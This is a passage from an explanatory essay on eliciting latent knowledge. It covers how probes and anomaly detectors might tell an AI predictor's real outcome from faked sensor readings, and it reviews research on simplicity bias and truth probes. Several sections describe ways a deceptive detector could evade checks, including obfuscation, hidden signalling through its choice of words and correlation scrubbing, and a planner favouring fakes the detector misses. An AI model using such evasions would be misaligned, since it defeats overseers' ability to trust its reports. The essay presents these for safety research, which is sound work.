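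When a labeller's mistake is learnable, the rule "report the outcome, except when the plan uses this trick" would fit all 10,000 labels, as the belief tracker does. With the earlier lengths of 200 bits for the outcome tracker and 230 for the belief tracker, a 20-bit exception would leave the patched outcome tracker 10 bits shorter, but a second exception of the same length would make it 10 bits longer. A labeller with one blind spot therefore does less damage than a labeller with many, because the belief tracker's model of the person covers all of them at once.

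Christiano and colleagues suggest several ways to limit the damage from wrong labels. Developers could penalise an answer only if people find it unambiguously worse than an alternative. They could have an AI critic point out how a label might be wrong, then leave out any case in which people lose confidence. They could also identify the few labels that most affect the answers to hard questions, and recheck or discard them. A learner that needs only 10,000 labels can tolerate an error rate well below one in 10,000, but with a billion labels the rate might have to be near one in a billion. These measures help only if the outcome tracker would have some advantage under perfect labels.

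### Five penalties and their counterexamples

Developers may be able to create that advantage themselves, by training the detector to minimise:

label loss + λ × penalty

Here λ sets the weight of the penalty. If both trackers fit the labels equally well, training should favour the one with the smaller penalty. Christiano and colleagues examine five penalties and describe, for each, a possible situation in which it selects a bad detector.

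A penalty on complexity, such as one on the size of the detector's weights, fails when translating between the predictor's concepts and the person's requires a long description. Training a separate detector for a single question shortens the translation, which then involves only a few of the person's concepts, while the belief tracker still needs the person's whole model. But if the predictor's concepts are different enough from the person's, translating even one concept may require a longer description than the person does.

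Penalising computation time looks more promising. The outcome tracker can reuse the hard inference the predictor has already done, whereas the belief tracker has to start again from the footage. This helps only if the training cases make the person's inference hard. An encrypted message on the vault wall would do that, but both trackers might fail on it, in which case it wouldn't separate them. The outcome tracker might also be slow if it has to read a large part of a predictor with 10¹³ nodes. Christiano and colleagues cannot rule out a clever dataset on which the outcome tracker is reliably faster, and they find this counterexample much less discouraging than the earlier ones.

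The third penalty counts all the computation needed to produce the variables a detector reads. In one example, a robber hides the theft of a diamond behind a fake screen, which rips long afterwards. The outcome tracker can answer once the predictor has computed that the theft occurs, but the belief tracker has to wait until the predictor has computed whether the footage will ever reveal the theft. The counterexample is the rival described earlier, which outputs "safe" once it can show that the diamond will be there or will seem to be. This rival can stop even sooner than the outcome tracker.

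The fourth penalty applies to detectors that would work with many different predictors. An outcome tracker might check whether the predictor's 38th and 187th nodes are equal, a check that would be meaningless in a predictor arranged differently. The belief tracker needs only the footage, so it would still work. Description length gives a reason to prefer the more specific detector, because a translation between the predictor and the person's model also contains information about the predictor. Describing the predictor together with its translator may therefore take fewer bits than describing it with a belief tracker.

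A belief tracker can fake this dependence by checking a random detail of the predictor before each answer and outputting nonsense if the detail is wrong. It then has to store a description of the predictor, which adds a lot of complexity unless the predictor is simple to describe. A physics simulation could have a short description because it applies the same few laws to an enormous number of atoms.

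The last penalty targets strange patterns across many inputs. In the earlier example with repeated memory accesses, the belief tracker assigns a probability of about 25% each to a safe diamond and a faked picture, but well under 1% to both together. Independent events with those probabilities would coincide about 6% of the time, and the outcome tracker treats the two as independent. Developers could penalise the belief tracker's unexplained negative correlation.

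To avoid the penalty, a belief tracker could look for such correlations in its own answers and remove them. It would need to know in which direction the person's expectations are wrong, but a model twice the size of the person's might be enough to find this out without running the full predictor. If the predictor is a trillion times larger than the person's model, running the model that is twice the size repeatedly would still take relatively little compute. Christiano and colleagues call their case against consistency checks far from watertight, and think that some check may give translation a large advantage.

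They also suggest using consistency to shorten the translation itself. The detector could specify that diamonds are rare, hard and sparkly and occur in the Earth's mantle, then search for a translation that agrees with these facts, instead of specifying which arrangement of quarks is a diamond. A few facts may be enough to single out diamonds, whereas a belief tracker has to include everything the person believes about them. But the search could still return a belief tracker unless the specification excludes it, and it's unclear whether any short specification can.

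### Counterexamples from the prize contest

The Alignment Research Center received 197 further proposals when it offered prizes in early 2022, and paid $274,000 for the best. Some of the proposals were to identify a belief tracker by what it contains. If a belief tracker reasons like a person, another model should be able to reuse parts of it to predict human behaviour, so developers could penalise detectors that help with such predictions.

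The counterexample is an obfuscated belief tracker, whose computation is scrambled so that it gives the same answers but is useless for anything else. It passes the new test. Scrambling makes it longer and slower, but not necessarily longer and slower than translation. If translation takes 10,000 bits, belief tracking 2,000 and scrambling another 1,000, the obfuscated version is still 7,000 bits shorter than the outcome tracker.

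Other proposals reward a detector whose answers help a second AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. A belief tracker could pass information to the second AI through its choice of words, or through its answers to questions that nobody can check. Developers can restrict the wording and demand consistent answers, but the tracker may still have some freedom in what it says. For example, the Center points out that a claim about what is happening on the dark side of the Moon has no bearing on the other answers. The Center considers it a substantive further assumption that a tracker can send information efficiently this way, and it gave prizes to proposals that failed only under that assumption.

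Another idea is to require a detector's answers to change only slightly when the predictor's internal state changes slightly. This works badly if the predictor represents the world in sentences, because inserting "not" barely changes a sentence but can reverse its meaning. The outcome tracker's answers would then change more abruptly than the belief tracker's.

One group of proposals tries to prevent translation from becoming long. Developers train a series of increasingly capable predictors and adapt the detector to each in turn, penalising only the change from one detector to the next. For the first predictor, translation may be the shortest rule. Updating the translation should then always require a smaller change than replacing it with a model of a person. According to the Center, this resembles a common optimistic view among machine-learning researchers that a system which is honest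 early in training will stay honest because doing so takes only small updates.

The counterexample is a predictor that develops a second, unrelated method of making predictions. The new method might contribute very little to the output at first, but the outcome tracker would immediately need a complete translation for it. A belief tracker for the new method could be shorter than that translation. The resulting detector would report the outcome when the predictor represents it in the old way, and a person's belief when the predictor represents it in the new way.

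Many of these counterexamples assume that belief tracking is much simpler and faster than translation. They are good reasons to doubt that a penalty works in every possible case, which is the standard the Center sets. But they do not show how often the assumption holds for networks that people train. If translation is the shorter of the two, obfuscation increases the belief tracker's disadvantage.

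### Evidence that networks favour simple functions

This matters only if neural networks are biased towards simple functions, and several experiments indicate that they are. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) used a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one binary output. The inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions. The researchers drew up to ten billion random settings of the weights, without training the network, and counted how often each function appeared.

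All the frequent functions were simple, meaning that each one's list of 128 outputs had low complexity on a standard compression measure. The researchers extrapolated from the frequencies they observed and estimated that the probabilities of different functions span 39 orders of magnitude. They also trained the network on part of various target functions, and it generalised poorly when the target was complex.

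A preference for simple functions might coexist with good generalisation without causing it. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, tested this by weakening the preference. They took a ten-layer network with the same 128 input combinations and drew its initial weights from a wider distribution, which makes complex functions more common. They trained it on 64 of the combinations until it made no errors, tested it on the other 64, and repeated this from 1,000 different initial settings.

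The network with the weaker preference generalised significantly worse on simple targets, and both versions did badly on very complex ones. Widening the initial weights also increased errors on two standard image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the preference and observed the effect.

Even the weakened network had a strong bias towards simplicity, with its simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. This bias was too weak to offset the growth in the number of functions, which roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. A prior that halves the probability of each function with each extra bit only just offsets that growth. In the network with the stronger bias, the total probability at each level of complexity was nearly constant.

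The same arithmetic complicates the 30-bit example, which compared one outcome tracker with one belief tracker. If a billion variants of the belief tracker, each 30 bits longer than the outcome tracker, all fit the trusted labels, together they are about as probable as the outcome tracker.

Language models have a similar bias towards simplicity. Goldblum and colleagues generated number sequences from short formulas, such as (2 + *i*) × *i*, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The probability that GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of the shortest formula for it, and larger versions assigned simple sequences more probability than smaller ones did. Untrained GPT-2 models with random weights also produced simpler sequences than chance would, so the bias doesn't come entirely from training data.

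In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) studied a choice more like the one between two trackers. They built datasets in which a simple feature and several more complex ones could each predict the label. They measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a classifier needs to separate the classes using that feature alone. After training, they randomised some features to see which the networks relied on. On two artificial datasets, randomising the simple feature reduced the AUC to 0.5, while randomising all the complex features left it at 1.0. The networks relied only on the simple feature, even when more complex features were added.

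This is worrying for a detector because, on the trusted diamond programs, a network that behaved this way would rely on whether all the readings are good and ignore everything else, including the diamond.

### From small functions to detectors

We can reasonably conclude that training has some preference for simplicity, but it is much harder to conclude anything about the two trackers. Applying the Boolean results naively would favour the belief tracker, which is the wrong one. On hard positives that people accept, the belief tracker's list of answers is "safe" repeated, which compresses to almost nothing. The outcome tracker's list contains both "safe" and "gone". If a fifth of 100 such cases are fake, in no particular pattern, recording which ones takes about 72 bits. The outcome tracker can avoid storing those bits only by reading the answers from the predictor.

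The Boolean experiments do not measure that kind of saving, because they start from random weights. Developers would start from a trained predictor, which may favour a different rule. A randomly initialised network would be very unlikely to contain either tracker. The relevant measure for a detector is how much the predictor must change to become each tracker.

People may also misjudge what is simple for a network. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that a preference for simplicity can harm some groups even when the data is balanced and has no obvious shortcut, because some groups' data is more complex for the model than others'. "Is the diamond there?" is a simpler question for a person than "What would a viewer conclude?", but that is only weak evidence that it is simpler for the predictor.

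Results about features are also hard to apply to large predictors. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that earlier work relied on partly artificial datasets because "feature" had no general, rigorous definition. They give such a definition for networks with one hidden layer. A large predictor has many layers, and "the diamond is in the vault" may not correspond to any single feature in it.

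Simplicity may not be decisive either. Mingard and colleagues describe it as one of many biases that networks probably have, and suspect that much of the progress in systems like GPT-4 comes from the other biases. The theory that Valle Pérez and colleagues use gives only an upper limit on a function's probability. This limit falls as complexity rises, so complex functions must be improbable, but simple functions can be improbable too.

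Measuring K(*f* | *p*) for the outcome tracker and a real predictor would give more direct evidence. Nobody can compute it exactly, but the size of any probe that correctly reads the outcome from the predictor's activations gives an upper limit. Researchers can look for a small probe in the laboratory, where they know the outcomes of the hard cases. If they find one, they still have to check whether an equally small probe would read what people believe.

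## The assumption that the model represents the outcome accessibly

A small probe can report the outcome only if the predictor has already computed it and stored it in a form the probe can use. The hope that this is so combines four claims:

- The predictor computes the outcome.
- A linear probe can read the outcome from the predictor's activations.
- The outcome is more *salient* than what people would believe, meaning that the model represents it more strongly and accessibly.
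- The same representation serves easy and hard cases.

One of these can be true without the others, though evidence for one is often taken as evidence for all of them. In the function correctness dataset, for instance, a model could predict test results without computing whether the function was correct.

A predictor can also have all the relevant information in a form that a linear probe can't use. Suppose the diamond is at the front or the back of the vault's list, and the robber takes the item at the front or the back. The robber gets the diamond if the two positions match. If front is 1 and back is −1, the diamond is stolen at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) but not at (1, −1) or (−1, 1), and no straight line separates the thefts from the other cases. If the predictor stores both positions without combining them, a linear probe can't detect the theft.

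Even if the predictor represents the outcome in a readable form, that form may differ between cases. In an easy program, the predictor might detect a theft from a single line that removes an item, while in a hard one it has to track the list through many steps. A probe trained on easy programs may learn to read only the signal from that single line.

Researchers who have labels for the hard cases can test some of these claims separately. If a probe trained on those labels works, the predictor computes the outcome and a linear probe can read it. The supervised ceiling of Roger and colleagues measures this. If a probe trained only on easy labels then fails, either a rival feature was more salient or the predictor represents the outcome differently in the hard cases.

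### An example with two features

The argument from equal fit can still apply to a detector that reads activations, even though such a detector doesn't depend on what people can see. The activations may represent what people would believe as well as the actual outcome, and a probe that reads either one could fit the trusted labels equally well.

Suppose each activation consists of two numbers, an outcome feature and a belief feature. The outcome feature is 1 if the diamond is there and −1 if it isn't. The belief feature is *s* if a person would think the diamond is there and −*s* if they wouldn't, so *s* is the strength of the belief feature relative to the outcome feature. Trusted cases are then at (1, *s*) and (−1, −*s*), and a hard fake positive is at (−1, *s*).

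A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results, and calls the case real if the total is above zero. The maximum-margin probe is the one that leaves the widest gap between the two trusted groups for weights of a given size. Its weights are proportional to (1, *s*), which gives these scores:

| Case | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Real positive, trusted or hard | (1, *s*) | 1 + *s*² |
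| Trusted negative | (−1, −*s*) | −1 − *s*² |
| Hard fake positive | (−1, *s*) | *s*² − 1 |

The fake scores −0.75 when *s* is 0.5, so the probe rejects it, but it scores 3 when *s* is 2, so the probe classifies it as real. The classification changes at *s* = 1, where the features are equally strong, so the probe's cut-off no longer excludes the fake once belief is more salient than the outcome.

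The ranking is more robust because real positives always score 2 higher than fakes. Without noise, the AUROC is therefore 1 for any *s*. A developer could then separate them by raising the cut-off, but would have to find the right value without labels. Noise lowers the AUROC more as *s* grows. If each number has independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, the AUROC of this probe is 0.84 at *s* = 1, 0.67 at *s* = 3 and 0.56 at *s* = 10.

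Other probes that fit every trusted label can do much worse. At *s* = 2, a probe with weights (−1, 1) gives trusted positives a score of 1 and trusted negatives a score of −1, so it classifies them all correctly. But it gives fake positives a score of 3, which is higher than the score of any real positive, so its AUROC on the hard cases is 0. A probe with weights (0, 1) uses only the belief feature and has an AUROC of 0.5.

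Which of these probes a developer gets depends on how they train it. Both trusted activations lie on one line through the origin, so gradient descent from zero weights moves the probe only along that line and finds the maximum-margin direction. If the weights start random, the gradient from the trusted cases never changes the component perpendicular to the line. That component can reverse the ranking unless a penalty shrinks it or the component along the line outgrows it. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, which may leave many more directions undetermined.

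### Language models with a "Bob" mode

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) ran an encouraging early test in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned eight language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 datasets of yes-or-no questions. The resulting 96 models answer correctly if the name "Alice" is in the prompt and make systematic errors if the name is "Bob". In the addition dataset, for example, models prompted with "Bob" accept sums whose first digit is one too high, such as 45 + 31 = 86.

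The researchers trained linear probes on the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice in the prompt, and tested them on the hardest quarter, with Bob in the prompt. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.79 for predicting the correct answer. A probe trained to predict Bob's own answers scored 0.53, and one trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts scored 0.87 on the hard questions in her prompts. The best probe thus recovered 75% of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance, and the other supervised probes recovered between 60% and 72%. When the probes did not have to generalise from easy to hard questions, the best one recovered 89%.

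Mallen and colleagues note that training on Alice's prompts is ambiguous, because a probe could learn either the correct answer or what the model is about to output. In the middle layers, probes mostly learned the correct answer. In later layers, some learned the output instead and repeated Bob's errors. The researchers therefore used the earliest layer at which a probe performed nearly as well as at its best layer, measured on the kind of question it was trained on. Developers could apply that rule without labels for hard cases.

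These results show that an easy-to-hard probe can find the truth in a model that outputs falsehoods. But Bob's errors are easier to rule out than a belief tracker, because his rules are also wrong about easy questions and so conflict with Alice's labels, whereas a belief tracker fits every trusted label. The models also learned the errors through light fine-tuning, after they had learned about the world from text. When the researchers adjusted all the weights instead of a small added set, the best probe's recovery fell from 76% to 69% on the models they compared. Recovery rose with the capability of the original model, which gives some reason for optimism about larger models.

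### Searching for truth by its consistency

If labels cannot single out the truth, perhaps its logical structure can. A statement and its negation can't both be true, and a model's representation of truth should respect this. Collin Burns and colleagues used the idea in 2022 in *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), a way of training a probe almost without labels. For each question, they make two copies of the text, one ending in "yes" and the other in "no". The probe gives each copy a probability of being true, *p*(yes) and *p*(no), and training minimises:

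loss = [*p*(yes) − (1 − *p*(no))]² + min(*p*(yes), *p*(no))²

The expression in square brackets is zero if the probabilities add up to 1. The other term penalises a probe that achieves consistency by outputting 0.5 for everything.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2023) proves that the loss does not single out truth. A probe can reach the lowest possible loss by tracking any feature *h* that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. If *p*(yes) = *h* and *p*(no) = 1 − *h*, both terms of the loss are zero. As with the trusted labels, the probe that training finds depends on inductive bias.

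They also ran experiments on three models with up to 70 billion parameters. In one experiment, the task was to judge whether a film review was positive. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, the unsupervised methods did no better than chance. Many of the probes instead classified the prompts by which word they contained. Some CCS probes did this perfectly and others didn't, though they differed only in their random starting weights.

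Another experiment is closer to the belief tracker. The prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, then gave a randomly chosen opinion of the review as hers. The unsupervised probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. With an instruction-tuned model, the result was similarly clear only when the prompt emphatically repeated the opinion several times.

The researchers then removed the explicit opinion. In the prompt's worked examples, Alice always misclassified texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism, and the probes had to classify a new text on which she had not commented. When the text was about a company, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would have given, but they were still accurate on other topics. The other unsupervised methods mostly gave the correct answer.

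Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a probe in the explicit experiment may not represent Alice's opinion at all, and might only detect whether two words in the prompt match. They also report that probes trained on correct labels worked well throughout, but this gives limited reassurance about tampering detectors. Alice's stated opinions were random, so about half the correct labels contradicted them, which ruled out a probe that tracked her opinion. The labels in a trusted set never contradict the person, so they can't rule out a probe that tracks the person's opinion.

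One reply to these experiments is that a model probably has only a few features as consistent as truth, so developers could find them all and pick the right one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this because representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people would help a model predict the internet text it is trained on. Any reasonably coherent person's beliefs also satisfy basic rules of logic, so adding more consistency rules may not exclude the features that represent them.

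CCS can use unlabelled hard cases, but these did not help in the tests with Alice and Bob. Mallen and colleagues found that CCS recovered 54% of the gap when they trained it on Alice's easy questions and only 15% when they trained it on all the questions. For a related method, which finds the direction in which the two copies of a question differ most, the share recovered fell from 54% to 36%.

### Do truth probes transfer?

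Many researchers have trained *truth probes*, which classify statements as true or false from a language model's activations. They usually test these probes on ordinary facts rather than on tampering, but the tests show whether a probe trained on one kind of question still works on another.

A probe can fail badly on statements that differ from its training statements by a single word. Marks and Tegmark reported in 2023 that truth probes often transfer between datasets. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares some of their results with those of classifiers that use only the wording of the statements. In one comparison, a probe was trained on statements that one number is larger than another. On statements that one number is smaller than another, it was right 7% of the time in a model with 13 billion parameters and 55% of the time in one with 70 billion, while the wording-only classifier was always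 wrong.

These reversals would occur if the probe tracked the order of the numbers. The larger number comes first in a true "larger than" statement and last in a true "smaller than" statement, so a probe for number order would be right about every "larger than" statement and wrong about every "smaller than" statement. This is the same reversed ranking as in the two-feature example, with number order in place of belief.

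Negation can have the same effect. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated versions. In layers 4 to 10 of a 32-layer Llama model, the probes were nearly perfect on the original kind of statement, but their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0. Probes trained the same way on the middle layers worked well on both.

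Poulis and colleagues also varied the difficulty of the questions. An easy statement was that exactly two cities in a list of two were in France, and a harder one was a similar statement about a list of five. A probe trained on the harder statements had an AUROC of 0.82 on statements of that kind, so the model represented at least some of the answer in a readable form. A probe trained on the easy statements had an AUROC of only 0.57 on the harder ones.

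This is probably because the model can check a list of two by comparing each city with the country, without counting. If so, easy and hard cases use different computations, and a probe that detects the result of one may not detect the result of the other. However, the hard statements are also longer, so the researchers cannot rule out that length contributed to the failure. They also tested only models with up to 9 billion parameters.

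In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) used a larger Llama model, with 70 billion parameters. Their probes transferred well between definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics, but failed (AUROC about 0.55) on sycophantic lies, in which the model gives up its original answer to agree with a user who claims to be an expert.

A probe trained on all of these kinds of data together worked on all of them. Ying and colleagues infer that the model contains general truth directions that training on a single kind of data fails to find. This is encouraging evidence about what the activations contain, but the joint training used labelled examples of the sycophantic lies, and a developer with only trusted cases has no labelled examples from the hard set.

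A successful joint probe may not be reading a shared representation. Suppose easy cases have activations (1, 0) when the outcome is good and (−1, 0) when it is bad, while hard cases have (0, 1) and (0, −1) respectively. A probe with weights (1, 1) classifies all four correctly by adding two unrelated features. A probe trained only on the easy cases has weights (1, 0) and gives every hard case a score of zero. Ying and colleagues suggest that their general directions may be combinations of this kind. Their evidence is that adjusting the model along one of them made it slightly worse at preferring correct answers, while adjusting it along most of the more specialised directions made it better.

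Researchers disagree about how much to infer from the angles between probes. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes for different tasks mostly point in nearly unrelated directions and often fail to transfer, and presented this as evidence against a universal representation of truth. Ying and colleagues object that the usual measure of angle counts thousands of dimensions along which activations barely vary as much as it counts the rest. When they weighted each dimension by its variation, the similarity between two probes explained 98% of the variation in how well they transferred, compared with 56% for the usual measure. The angles are therefore weak evidence against a shared direction, although the probes did often fail to transfer.

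Some of these failures may disappear in more capable models. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that whether a probe still works on negated statements depends more on the language model than on the probe. According to Poulis and colleagues, that study found that probes transferred well across simple logical changes but less well to question-answering datasets. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that, on medical questions, changes in style left the truth direction largely intact, but moving from one collection of exam questions to another broke it.

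A tampering detector has to generalise much further than from one medical exam to another. Current evidence supports the claim that models often represent simple facts in a way that a linear probe can read, but there is much less evidence that a probe trained on easy cases will still read the right thing on harder ones.

### Hard cases with a tempting alternative

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct recent test of salience. The test used pretrained Llama 3.1 models and two main approaches: *easy-to-hard* methods, which learn from labelled easy questions, and *unsupervised* methods, which use unlabelled examples of the hard task. The easy questions were the "larger than" statements described above. Preliminary tests with more datasets gave similar results.

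For one hard task, the researchers showed the 8-billion-parameter model a maths problem with one correct and one incorrect solution. In some versions, the prompt also gave a professor's answer, which matched one of the two solutions at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy on these versions. Adding unusual punctuation to one solution mostly changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its grammatical tense mostly changed it by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion is the most salient of the three features for the model.

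Two further tests used texts that already contained a competing feature. When the prompt asked whether a political statement was factually correct, most methods gave answers that matched its political leaning better than its correctness. When the prompt asked whether a news comment was sexually explicit, most gave answers that matched its toxicity about as well as its explicitness, or better. A third test trained the unsupervised methods mostly or entirely on harmless sequences of computer commands, then asked every method to detect malicious ones.

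No method did well throughout:

| Method | How it works | Notable results |
|---|---|---|
| Easy-to-hard probe | Learns from number comparisons | AUROC of 0.87 on malicious commands with the 70-billion-parameter model, but 0.67 with the smaller one |
| CCS probe | Looks for consistent, confident answers | Followed political leaning; did much worse on maths when every training solution was correct |
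| Principal-component probe | Reads the direction of greatest difference between paired answers | Followed political leaning; did much worse on maths when every training solution was correct |
| Bootstrapped prompting | Gives the model its own earlier answers as examples | The only method to favour sexual explicitness over toxicity when asked to; still followed political leaning |
| Ensembles of principal-component probes | Combine up to 256 probes | The only methods that did not favour political leaning over correctness |

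The researchers tried two ways of combining information. They trained a probe jointly on the CCS loss for the hard cases and the labels for the easy cases, hoping the easy labels would exclude irrelevant features. They also built an ensemble of many probes, weighting each by how well it agreed with the others or how well it did on the easy questions. Neither approach worked reliably, although some ensembles were more robust to some features, as the test with political statements shows.

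These experiments are closer to a real detector's situation than most of the truth-probe tests, because the easy labelled cases don't involve the competing features. They are comparisons of numbers, with no political leaning or professor's opinion, so a probe could fit them perfectly and still respond to a professor's opinion in a hard case.

These experiments may overstate the danger because the prompt states the professor's answer outright. A real predictor would have to infer what a person would conclude from complicated evidence, and that conclusion might be much less salient. The experiments may also understate the danger, because the answers of a professor who is right at random are easier to distinguish from the truth than those of a labeller who is nearly always right.

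Canavan and colleagues used the larger model to test another weakness, mixing maths problems with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good detector should give less confident answers on the opinions, but the methods' answers were about as confident there as on the maths. A detector of this kind might still give a confident answer even if the predictor had never computed whether the diamond was safe.

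### Truth and human belief in models trained on text

A model trained on human writing may represent what people think more saliently than what is true. The next word in a text depends on what the writer believes, and the facts affect it mainly by influencing that belief. When a writer is mistaken, a model that represents the mistake will predict the text better than one that represents only the truth.

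But a model may also represent the truth prominently, because one fact about the world can help it predict what many different writers will report, what their instruments will show and what will happen next. A particular person's belief helps it predict only that person and others who share the belief. Which of the two is represented more prominently therefore depends on the data and cannot be determined from logical consistency alone.

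Models can represent both what is true and what people believe. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) trained one probe to tell true statements from false ones, and another to tell falsehoods that people of a past era believed from falsehoods they did not. The two probes pointed in almost unrelated directions. This helps developers who want to read the truth without also reading what people believe, but it also means that a linear probe can find what people believe. The result is less informative about the hardest cases, which involve mistakes that nobody has yet recognised. The paper also warns that truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is instead of what the model believes.

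A model can also come to represent a false belief as true. *Believe It or Not* (2025) implanted false facts in language models through further training, then applied truth probes trained on general knowledge. With the more effective implanting methods, the probes classified the implanted falsehood as true and the original fact as false. If a predictor learned a common human mistake in this way, even a perfect outcome tracker would repeat it, and no choice of probe would help.

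Later training may matter as much as the pretraining text. Ying and colleagues compared chat models with their base models. Probes trained on definitions, facts, logic and fiction had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in two of the base models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the corresponding chat models. Training the models to be better assistants apparently made their sycophantic answers look less like their other falsehoods.

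A predictor trained only on sensor readings would be much less likely to represent what people believe, especially if no people appear in its data. The assumption that the outcome is more salient than human belief is therefore more plausible for such a predictor. The greater risk would then be that a detector tracks the measurements instead of the outcome. But developers may prefer to start from a language model, as Roger and colleagues did, and the resulting predictor could represent both human beliefs and the measurements.

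### Choosing a detector by its internal features

Developers could also inspect what a detector relies on and remove anything that looks wrong. This needs no labels for hard cases, because the extra information comes from people's understanding of the features. The general problem is to tell from the internals of two classifiers that agree on every available case which one does the intended task.

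*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) solves a simple version of this problem. The researchers trained a classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses, using the activations of a language model with 70 million parameters. Gender and profession predicted the labels equally well in this data. On a balanced set that also included female professors and male nurses, the classifier's answers matched gender 87% of the time and profession 62%.

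The researchers then used *sparse autoencoders*, which break a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. People can often guess what a feature represents from the words that activate it. The researchers found the 67 features that contributed most to the classifier's answers and judged that 55 concerned gender. Switching off those 55 raised accuracy on profession to 89%. Retraining the classifier on the same ambiguous biographies then raised it to 93%, the same accuracy as a classifier trained on balanced labels.

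This does get around equal fit, since no label distinguished gender from profession. But it worked because people could recognise the unwanted features, such as one that was active on female names. A feature for "this is true" and a feature for "a well-informed person would think this is true" would be active on the same examples in every case people can check. The developer could not tell the two features apart by looking at those examples, and so would face the original problem again.

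Tampering may be an easier case than this, because a measurement tracker has to rely on features about the cameras and other sensors, while an outcome tracker may not. But the predictor may also use camera features legitimately, for example to infer from early footage of a robber at the door that the diamond has gone. To tell whether a use of such a feature is legitimate, developers would need to know how the predictor reaches its conclusion from the feature, as well as when the feature is active.

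## The assumption that faked results come from a different internal mechanism

Developers may not need to find the diamond inside the predictor at all. In every trusted positive, the predictor expects good readings because the diamond is there. If it expects good readings in a hard case for some other reason, developers can treat that case as suspect without knowing what the reason is. This is the idea of *mechanistic anomaly detection*, which Paul Christiano set out in 2022 in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. ARC is the Alignment Research Center, which ran the ELK prize. The method has four steps:

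1. Collect trusted cases in which the diamond appears safe and really is.
2. Explain why the predictor, given these inputs, so often predicts good readings.
3. Take a hard case with good predicted readings and check whether the same explanation accounts for them.
4. If it doesn't, flag the case.

The explanation has to refer to the predictor's weights and inputs, because "training made it match reality" is equally true when the predictor correctly predicts a false picture.

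The predicted images contain millions of pixels, agree between cameras and stay consistent over time, so there is a lot to explain. A simple predictor might treat the diamond as a basic object that persists by default. A more detailed one might derive the same images from light reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same only because the robber made the fake reflect light in the same way, so the usual explanation fails.

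Christiano argues that the normal explanation for a diamond staying the same would fail even if a robber swapped it for a replica that was exact down to the atom. A diamond normally stays the same because its atoms resist small disturbances, whereas the swap is a huge disturbance that happens to leave the arrangement unchanged. If a robber somehow left the normal reason intact, Christiano thinks it plausible to say that they hadn't stolen the diamond.

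This detector looks for unusual processing inside the predictor rather than unusual inputs, as an ordinary anomaly detector would. The memory accesses in the earlier example look innocent to people, but the predictor has to process them differently if it predicts a corrupted picture.

Labels play a smaller role here than in training a probe. They are needed only to show that the trusted positives are real, and no classifier has to learn "safe" and "gone" from them. Developers therefore avoid choosing between a classifier that tracks outcomes and one that tracks beliefs, but they must decide what counts as a new positive occurring for the same reason as the trusted ones.

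### Novel fakes and familiar successes

The method makes two assumptions, which can fail independently:

- **Fakes are novel.** Every hard fake positive depends on a mechanism that the trusted positives do not use. The detector misses any fake that uses a familiar mechanism.
- **Real positives are familiar.** Every hard real positive depends only on mechanisms that the trusted positives use. The detector wrongly flags any real positive that uses a new one.

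The different-cause assumption behind exclusion fine-tuning combines the two. Suppose there are 1,000 hard positives, and a detector recognises new mechanisms perfectly:

| Kind of hard positive | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Real, familiar mechanism | 800 | 0 |
| Real, new mechanism | 100 | 100 |
| Fake, new mechanism | 100 | 100 |

The detector flags 200 cases, half of them wrongly. Its Real vs Fake AUROC is still 0.94, because a real positive outscores a fake in eight-ninths of pairs and ties in the rest. Better novelty detection cannot reduce the false alarms, because the detector already classifies every case correctly as novel or not.

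These false alarms are tolerable if the planner has enough familiar plans, because the 800 plans it keeps are all real. False alarms become more common as robbers become more inventive and defences have to change. If 600 of the 900 real positives used new mechanisms, the detector would flag 700 cases to catch the same 100 fakes.

Failures of the other assumption, that fakes come from a different mechanism, are more dangerous. If 30 of the fakes in the table used a familiar mechanism, the detector would accept 830 cases, including those 30. If tampering is easier for a planner than protecting the diamond, the planner would tend to find the fakes that the detector accepts.

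### What counts as an explanation

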